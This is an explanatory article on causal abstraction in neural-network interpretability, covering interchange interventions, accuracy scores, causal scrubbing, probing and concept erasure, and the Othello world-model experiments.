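# Testing Whether Human-Interpretable Causal Models Abstract Trained Neural Networks

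## What it means for a causal model to abstract a neural network

Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for testing whether a neural network that gives the right answers computes them through concepts a person would recognise. A researcher writes down a small, step-by-step model of how someone might solve a task, then changes numbers inside the network and checks whether its answers change as the small model predicts. The framework is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks turn inputs into outputs by examining and altering their internal workings.

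The question bears fairly directly on AI safety. Someone who wants an AI to pursue something they value, such as a patient's health, needs to know whether the AI has a concept of health or only a concept of something that went along with health in its training data. Correct answers can't settle this, because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two models with identical behaviour can run radically different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail in new circumstances. The network's concepts may also be unfamiliar to people, because Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description.

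*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) says that showing an interpretable causal model abstracts a network can provide guarantees about how the network will behave, while a negative result could raise basic doubts about whether it is safe. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes the hope that people who know which high-level computation a network performs could steer it by translating a change in one of the computation's concepts into a change in the network's neurons. Both uses require a precise definition of what it means for a network to compute something in a particular way.

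### Three ways to solve one task

The standard example is a same-or-different task. Given four objects w, x, y and z, the task is to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C).

Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it requires recognizing a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it while pigeons have not, and that some theorists thought it required a kind of symbolic system that neural networks could not provide.

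A causal model of the task is a set of variables, each with its possible values, plus a rule for computing each variable from its causes. That rule is the variable's mechanism. Some variables are inputs, some are outputs, and the interesting ones lie in between. Geiger, Wu and colleagues compare three candidates:

| Causal model | What it computes first | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Both-equalities model | L, whether w = x, and R, whether y = z | Answer True if L and R agree |
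| Left-equality model | L only | Compare L with y and z directly |
| First-input model | V, a copy of w | Do all the comparing, from V, x, y and z |

All three give the correct answer on every input, so no number of test questions could tell them apart. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that a causal model with inputs connected directly to outputs, and nothing in between, can represent any behaviour. It gives LIME as an example of a method that represents only this input-output behaviour. LIME is a popular technique that explains a network's predictions by fitting a simpler model to its inputs and outputs, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically, even if their internal structures differ.

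An intervention does separate the candidates. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the input A, B, C, D, L and R are both False in the both-equalities model, so they agree and the answer is True. If we hold R at True, the answer changes to False, although the third and fourth objects still differ. This intervention is impossible in the left-equality model because it has no variable R.

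In the first-input model, an intervention sets V to an object rather than a truth value. Changing V from A to B on the same input makes the left pair match and flips the answer. Changing V from A to C doesn't change the answer, because C also differs from x. The effect of setting V therefore depends on x, unlike the effect of setting L.

More than one of the candidate models can fit the same network. Removing R from the both-equalities model and connecting y and z directly to the answer gives exactly the left-equality model. A network that computes both equalities therefore also fits the left-equality model, which describes it in less detail.

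### The network as a causal model

A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The activations come in layers, and the mechanism for each one is the arithmetic that computes it from activations in earlier layers. Intervening means overwriting an activation partway through the computation and letting the rest run.

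The low-level causal model of a neural network is perfectly known, which is unusual in science. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) contrasts this with weather and human brains, where the low-level model is at best an approximation to something nobody can fully observe. But the neural network's low-level model consists of millions or billions of multiplications, and reading them does not tell anyone what the network is doing.

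Modern language models are transformers, and their anatomy determines where a researcher can intervene. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) credits this way of picturing a transformer to Elhage and colleagues. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream after layer ℓ is

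h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. In a 40-layer model reading a 100-token text, a researcher could overwrite the stream at 4,000 combinations of layer and position, and the vector at each one typically has thousands of entries.

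A human concept may not occupy a single entry. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore often look at directions in activation space instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of entries, such as "the third plus half the seventh", and like a single entry, it has a value on every input. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, and a single direction is a one-dimensional subspace.

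### The condition for abstraction

If the both-equalities model is the hypothesis, it is the high-level model, H, and the network is the low-level model, L. (The italic letter *L* below still means the variable for the left equality.) An alignment map connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and includes a translation, τ, from the values of each group to values of its variable. Any remaining activations don't represent a high-level variable.

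H is a constructive abstraction of L under that alignment map if, for every input x and every intervention i on the network that the map can translate,

τ( L with i, run on x ) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x)

One way to get a high-level result from a network and an intervention is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate what comes out. The other is to translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the high-level model. The condition holds when both ways always give the same result. Lorenz and Tull call this consistency requirement the fundamental rule of abstraction, and it appears in some form in every version of the theory they cover.

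In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that meets the condition. The inputs w, x, y and z are 0s and 1s. The first hidden layer has four units:

ReLU(w − x), ReLU(x − w), ReLU(y − z), ReLU(z − y)

Here ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. The first two units are equal exactly when w = x, and the last two exactly when y = z. Call the sum of the first two a and the sum of the last two b. Through a second hidden layer, the network goes on to compute

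output = ReLU( |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) )

An output of 0 means True, and any output above 0 means False. If both pairs match, the output is 0. If both differ, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98 and the output is again 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 0.01.

The alignment map sends the first two units of the first hidden layer to *L* and the last two to *R*, where each pair counts as True when its two values are equal. It does not use the second hidden layer. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 0, 1 and the network outputs 0.01, which means False. Overwriting the last two units with zeros lowers the output to 0, which means True. This corresponds to fixing *R* at True in the high-level model. Since *L* is already True, the two match and the high-level model also outputs True.

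Causal abstraction requires more than matching behaviour. The first-input model agrees with this network on all sixteen possible inputs but is not an abstraction of it, because nothing in the hidden layers could represent a copy of w. Inputs that begin 0, 0 and inputs that begin 1, 1 produce identical values in both hidden layers if the rest of the input is the same.

### Which interventions count

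The definition depends heavily on the phrase "that the map can translate". On the same input, 1, 1, 0, 1, suppose someone writes 0.001 and 0 into the first two units. The numbers are unequal, so a translation that only checks equality sets *L* to False. *R* is also False, so the high-level model answers True. But the network's output is now about 0.008, which stands for False. The two routes give different answers, even though the network was built specifically to make them agree.

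But no input of 0s and 1s ever gives that unit the value 0.001. Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to interventions that use values that actually occur in the network on its possible inputs, and under that restriction the example still holds. The restriction seems fair for explaining how the network handles its ordinary inputs, but less useful to someone worried about what the network does when something pushes it into an unusual state.

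The definition of constructive abstraction goes back to *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which is not about neural networks. One of its examples is an election with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. A high-level model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the vote count with a variable for who won. Airing an advertisement is the same intervention at both levels. Forcing one voter to vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart, because the group's total also depends on how the other 32 vote.

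Beckers and Halpern wanted a strict definition because the looser one then in use, from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), can count two unrelated models as transformations of each other. This happens when the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and only one set of background conditions ever occurs. Allowing few interventions leaves the high-level model almost unconstrained. The same holds for tests on networks, where the strength of an abstraction claim depends largely on the range of interventions tested.

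Defining abstraction in terms of separate groups of activations is also too strict because trained networks tend to spread a concept over many units and reuse those units for other concepts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extend the theory by re-describing the activations in new coordinates, without losing information, and then applying the same condition. High-level variables can then correspond to subspaces of the activation space. They use the extended theory to define many interpretability methods in the same terms, and most work on language models in this tradition now uses their vocabulary.

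Lorenz and Tull see no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) goes further and objects that the debate has rested on intuitions about which models should count as abstractions. In its example, a high-level model satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, a weaker one than constructive abstraction, even though moving up from the low-level model does not preserve the accuracy of its claims about the effects of interventions. This objection to the general theory has less force for a neural network, where a researcher can carry out the interventions and observe their effects.

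### Exact and approximate abstraction

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes this condition as a hard equivalence, meaning that one model either is or is not an abstraction of the other. A single failed intervention is enough to break it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues think perfect abstraction is unlikely in networks that learn complex real-world tasks. In practice, researchers therefore ask how closely the condition holds.

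Approximate abstraction measures how far apart the results of the two routes are. The measurement depends on how the researcher defines that distance, which interventions they try and how often, and how they combine the distances into one number. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, proposed taking the largest distance over all interventions. Much of the later work on networks takes an average instead.

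*Causal Abstraction* gives an arithmetic example in which the average and worst-case error differ widely. It compares the last digit of the sum of two whole numbers with the sum of their last digits. For 12 and 13, both are 5. For 17 and 18, the first is 5 and the second is 15. The error is 10 when adding the last digits produces a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and 0 otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, while the worst is 10.

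*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* points out that distance is hard to define when the high-level values are symbols. There is no obvious sense in which "dog" is some number of units nearer to "mammal" than to "taxi". Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for networks, avoids the problem by reporting the share of interventions on which the network's answer matches the high-level model's prediction. The score can be 95% whether the failures are scattered at random or all occur on one kind of input. Geiger and colleagues allow for this difference in principle, suggesting that some domains of inputs may demand a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while for others it matters less.

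## Interchange interventions and how agreement is scored

Researchers usually test a high-level model on a trained network with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input while fixing part of its internal state to the value it has on a second input, called the source input. Every copied value is therefore one that the network produces on some input, unlike the 0.001 in the earlier example. Lorenz and Tull treat agreement under such swaps as a weaker condition than constructive abstraction. The method is also called activation patching, although Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers use that name for cruder edits too, such as setting activations to zero.

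### One swap, step by step

Suppose the hypothesis is the both-equalities model, and the alignment map assigns the variable *R* to some part of the network's state. Researchers often call that part a site. *PLOT* (2026) lists several kinds, including a subset of neurons, selected directions and a full layer's activation vector. A test of *R* then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the value at the site.
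2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the site with the stored value and let the rest of the computation continue from there.
3. Read the network's answer.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model: compute *R* from the source input, insert it into the run on the base input, and read the answer.
5. Compare the two answers.

One swap in the hand-built network from the previous section uses 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source. The last two units of the first hidden layer, which stand for *R*, hold 0, 1 on the base and 0, 0 on the source, so the swap sets both to zero. As in the earlier example, the network and the high-level model then both output True, so the swap succeeds. The correct answer for each input on its own is False, so the network can't have passed by copying the source's answer.

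The researcher treats the site's value on each input as representing the value of *R* on that input, so there is no need to specify how the site encodes *R*. Geiger and colleagues point out that this labelling fails if two inputs produce the same activations at the site but different values of *R*, in which case the abstraction also fails under that alignment map.

A swap can also change several variables at once, taking *L* from one source and *R* from another, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues check a similar hand-built network in which the objects are three shapes. Its 81 possible inputs allow 6,561 swaps for each variable alone and 531,441 for both together. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of the possible swaps.

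### From swaps to a score

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ L(b, s) = H(b, s) ]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. L(b, s) is the network's answer on b after the swap from s, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's answer after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

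With the correct alignment map, the hand-built network scores 100%. Now suppose a researcher mistakenly assigns *R* to the fourth unit alone, ReLU(z − y). That unit is 1 when y is 0 and z is 1, but it is 0 both when the objects match and when y is 1 and z is 0. Here are six swaps of the fourth unit:

| Base | Source | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after it | Network's answer after it | Agree? |
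|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | False | True | False | No |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | True | False | False | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | True | No |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | True | True | True | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | False | False | False | Yes |

Four of the six swaps agree, so the IIA is 67%. But in the last two, the answer should stay the same, so a swap that did nothing would pass. On the four swaps where the answer should change, the IIA is only 50%. The results are similar across all 256 possible pairs, with an IIA of 69% overall and 50% where the answer should change.

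Easy pairs can inflate the score much more than this. If the objects came in ten kinds instead of two, y and z would match on only 10% of random inputs. The base and source would then have the same value of *R* in 82% of pairs, and a site with no effect on the output would score 82%. A high IIA therefore means little unless we know how many of the interventions should have changed the answer.

It would also be a mistake to leave out all the easy pairs, because some of them show when a site is too large. For example, copying the entire first hidden layer transfers *L* as well as *R*. If the two inputs in a pair have the same *R* but different *L*, the network's answer then changes when it should stay the same.

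### What to compare a score with

Guessing between two equally common answers gives 50%, but a more useful baseline is often the score of a site where interventions don't change the network's answer. For a network that makes no mistakes, that score is the share of pairs for which the causal model predicts no change in the answer.

Researchers can also try the same swaps at random places in the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues, some of the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions, suppress the repeated name, and others then copy the remaining name to the output. Swaps at random places produced the predicted answer only 1% to 4% of the time. A sham hypothesis for a different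 task scored 1% or less.

In the same experiment, swaps at the heads that copy the name were too easy a test. They scored between 98.5% and 99.5% in all three versions of the network, which barely distinguished the versions. Presumably those heads are so close to the output that copying their activity is almost the same as copying the answer. Swaps at the heads that suppress the repeated name separated the versions better.

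The network's accuracy on the task also affects IIA. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues note that IIA is then just ordinary accuracy. A network that often gets the task wrong will usually fail some swaps even under a good alignment map. For example, one cut-down version of GPT-2 in *Circuit Condensation* had a task accuracy of 88.5% and an IIA of 84.5%. Task accuracy is only a rough guide, though, because IIA can exceed it if the swaps happen to involve mostly cases that the network handles well.

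Whole-state patching copies the entire activation vector at a site. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls it a rather crude baseline because the residual stream likely carries many variables at once, more than it has dimensions. This is another reason a good score is hard to interpret, since the swap may work because of any of those variables. Later methods therefore learn a smaller subspace to copy.

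### The first studies of language networks

The early tests used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) examined how BERT, an early transformer from Google, handles negation. Dancing entails moving, but negation reverses the direction, so not moving entails not dancing. The paper's high-level model computes the relation between the two words that differ between the sentences, and reverses it if "not" is present.

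After standard training, BERT didn't follow this rule. It correctly labeled 94% of the sentence pairs without negation but only 2% of those with it. Further training on negated sentences raised accuracy on the negated pairs to 90%, tested on words left out of that training. The researchers then looked for the word relation at three token positions in each of 12 layers, or 36 sites in total.

The researchers first trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations. These could recover the word relation at 34 of the 36 sites, which shows where the information is present but not whether BERT uses it. The researchers then tried swaps at the most promising site for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million in all, and searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The four largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

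If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. So BERT was using the word relation roughly as the causal model predicts on some inputs, but the largest group was still less than 4% of the examples. Larger groups may exist, because Geiger and colleagues say they used a quick search and tested only one site exhaustively.

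A year later, a much larger study, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), used pairs of sentences that combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model is a tree that compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues upwards until it has the relation between the whole sentences.

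The study compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions one word at a time. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

The study searched BERT by brute force for the tree's 14 intermediate variables. For each variable, it tested 11 of BERT's layers at the positions of the relevant words and of a few special marker tokens. This made 154 sets of experiments, which took a little over an hour each on average. At each site, the study took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs of them. Every test used a reduced high-level model with one intermediate variable, so the study never tested the whole tree at once.

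The score was again the size of the largest group of examples within which every swap worked. For almost all the variables, BERT had a group that Geiger and colleagues considered significant, while the BiLSTM's groups were much smaller. The best site for the relation between the two object phrases (such as "bread" in "no bread") was in BERT's fourth layer, above the position for the adjective in the first sentence.

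Two details weaken this result. First, a group needed only one pair whose answer should change, so a large group could consist mostly of easy pairs whose answer should stay the same. (The study also reports success rates for individual sites that count only changed answers.) Second, both networks were trained on labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, and these labels gave the values of the intermediate variables that the researchers later looked for. Without the labels, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The contrast between BERT and the BiLSTM still holds, since both were trained with the labels, but the study is weak evidence that a network would learn such a tree on its own.

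Probes were again far less selective than swaps. They detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every site, but swaps showed that only a few sites used it. The two methods agreed more closely on relations between single words, such as nouns and verbs.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a probe can mislead. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output depends only on the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but swapping that unit's value never changes the answer.

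A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that these methods required researchers to work out which alignment maps to test, and that they could miss a real structure by testing the wrong ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) returns to the groups of consistent examples, using them to find the kinds of input on which a high-level model fits the network without exception.

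### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions mainly test whether changing a variable has the right effect. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) tests whether everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant really is irrelevant, by randomising as much of the network as the hypothesis allows.

If a hypothesis assigns an activation to *R*, the algorithm replaces the activation with its value on a random input that has the same *R*. If the hypothesis gives an activation no role, the replacement can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making these replacements at each step, and then measures how well the network still performs. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, it might take the units for *L* from 0, 0, 1, 0 and the units for *R* from 0, 1, 1, 0. The first pair still matches and the second still differs, so the answer should remain False, and in the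 hand-built network it does. With the faulty map that assigns *R* to the fourth unit alone, the answer would stay the same 69% of the time, the same as the IIA.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A score of 0% corresponds to the loss with shuffled labels, and 100% to the network's normal loss. Two hypotheses that each covered part of the mechanism scored 84% and 88%, but a more specific hypothesis that combined them scored 72%.

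The group also tested an explanation of induction in a two-layer language model. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. The simple explanation recovered only 35% of performance. Adding several more routes for information to it raised this to 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that the work's core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked decently on many tiny networks, including ones that do modular arithmetic.

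In a comparison on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Erik Jenner and co-authors show that neither causal scrubbing nor interchange testing is simply stricter than the other. Causal scrubbing accepts the empty explanation that every part of the network matters and passes on all the information it receives, because this explanation permits no replacements that could change the network's performance. An interchange test rejects it, because the high-level model has to predict the answer after a swap. Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis whose errors cancel out, since it compares average performance, while IIA checks each swap separately.

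Causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary swap when information takes several routes. If activation B affects the output both directly and through activation C, an ordinary swap sends the same new value of B along both routes. Causal scrubbing gives each route its own copy of B and can take the copies from different inputs, so it may expose a hypothesis that works only when the copies agree. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

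Early interchange tests were also weak because they changed only one variable at a time. Jenner and co-authors describe a network that takes a majority vote among five nodes, for which these tests accept a wrong explanation. Causal scrubbing rejects that explanation, as do newer interchange tests that swap several variables together.

Some wrong hypotheses pass both tests. The tests measure only the final output, so a high-level model can include invented steps as long as they don't affect the answer. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't prove that a model with several intermediate variables is a causal abstraction of the network. It does prove this for a model with only one intermediate variable, like the reduced models in the 2021 study, provided the swaps cover every pair of inputs.

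Both tests also depend on the available inputs. Redwood Research notes that if two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one the network has detected. Interchange interventions have the same problem, because both features give the same prediction for every swap. For example, a concept of health would score the same as a concept of something that always accompanied health, until someone found inputs on which the two differ.

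## Causal probing: from decoding a concept to changing it

An interchange intervention can only insert a value that the network produces on some other input, but causal probing doesn't have this restriction. Researchers train a probe to decode a concept from the activations, use it to work out how the activations must change for the concept to take another value, then make that change and observe the network's behaviour. However, the edit depends on the probe, and a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the network works.

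### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on examples labelled with a property and stores the activation vector h at some site. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each value of the property. Training adjusts only W and b, and the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. A nonlinear probe is a small network with at least one hidden layer.

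Since the researcher supplies the labels, the probe may simply learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. In their control task, each word gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

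Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Simple probes find information that is easy to access, but a network may encode a useful property in a way that only a nonlinear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang found a partial compromise in shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%.

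Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probing method that looked highly selective by another test still scored 74% on random tags. Pimentel and colleagues object to judging probes by their simplicity at all. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about a property than the input does. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), their view is that a probe estimates how much information is accessible, and that the probe's simplicity alone doesn't justify a conclusion about the network.

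Even a perfectly accurate probe may decode information the network doesn't use, as in the small network that adds three numbers. Ravichander and colleagues found that trained networks also encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

### Erasing a property

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see what breaks. Suppose a linear probe reads a two-valued property along a direction w of length 1, so that the sign of w · h gives the value. The projection

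h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes exactly the part of h that this probe reads. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's score is 0.

After one projection, a linear probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. Each step multiplies the vector by a matrix P = I − wwᵀ, and the full edit is the product of these matrices.

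Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of projection to word vectors that carried gender associations. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear one still recovered gender 85% of the time. "Erased" therefore means only that a linear probe can't read the concept, and any later layers of a network, being nonlinear, may still use it. Repeated projection can also do unnecessary damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection worked about as well and disturbed the remaining space less.

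Amnesic probing uses erasure to test whether a network needs a property to make its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased six linguistic properties from BERT's final representations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, it removed as many random directions as the erasure had removed. Accuracy before any edit was about 94%, because the words were visible in the input.

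| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
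| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find phrase boundaries in BERT's vectors fairly well, yet erasing that information did no harm to the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random does nearly as much damage.

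The phrase-boundary result also has limits. Erasing phrase-boundary information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by about one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

### Setting a property to another value

A researcher can also set the property to a different value instead of erasing it. In the numerical example, subtracting twice as much gives (−0.4, −2.2), for which the probe's score is −2. This score is as far from zero as the original but has the opposite sign. Setting a new value lets the researcher make a more specific prediction than erasing the property does. For instance, if the edit changes a sentence's subject from singular to plural, the verb should change too.

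The researcher then has to decide whether the edit set the concept. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* describes how this can become circular. If a researcher accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the outcome matches the prediction, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the ordinary data. The researcher therefore needs a way to check the edit that doesn't depend on the behaviour the edit is supposed to explain.

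In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) provide such a check by training separate validation probes on different data and applying them to the edited activations. Completeness is how closely the validation probe's output matches the intended value. Selectivity is how little the edit changes the readout of other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for the gap between real and control accuracy.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

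The test used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edit should change whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural without affecting "keys". These are the best results in BERT's last layer for four of the six methods:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the value along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
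| FGSM | Sets the value using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection use the same classifiers here, so the large difference between them comes from how each method uses those classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure, because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were not trained on activations with number erased, so probe errors may account for some of the low score.

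AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on behaviour. At most edit strengths, it took BERT from choosing the right verb 98.6% of the time to almost never choosing it. But no method was reliable in every layer. Gradient edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to LLaMA and Pythia, language models that predict the next token.

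### The Othello network

The best-known use of causal probing is on a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board from the list requires tracking all the flips.

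*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw each game as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a move to one of the 60 playable squares, and was given no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

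The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, they changed one square at a time. If B′ is the board with the changed square, the edit repeats the step

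h′ = h − α × (gradient of the probe's error on B′ with respect to h)

This is gradient descent on the activations, with the probe held fixed. The researchers repeated the edit in five successive layers because later layers otherwise picked up information about the original board and partly undid the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the network builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it at several layers, so one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it.

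The researchers compared the N legal moves on each edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted both wrong moves and missing ones. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about one wrong move for every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. An interchange intervention could not have tested these boards, because it would need a source game to copy them from.

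### Black or white, mine or yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black or white. The earlier failure of linear probes had seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

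Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, but a linear probe can't, because it only adds up weighted activations. If the researchers had trained their linear probe only on positions with Black to move, where "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, the original labels should have worked.

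The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer and got 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the relative board even in a one-layer Othello network.

So whether the network appeared to have a linear board depended on the experimenter's choice of variable. Most people would describe each disc as "black or white", but the rules treat both players alike, so "mine or yours" is more convenient for predicting legal moves. The edits could not have settled which description was better, because changing a disc's color in any one position also changes whose it is, and both descriptions therefore predict the same new legal moves. The reason to prefer "mine or yours" is that a simpler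 probe can read it, and there is a similar dispute over how complex an alignment map may be.

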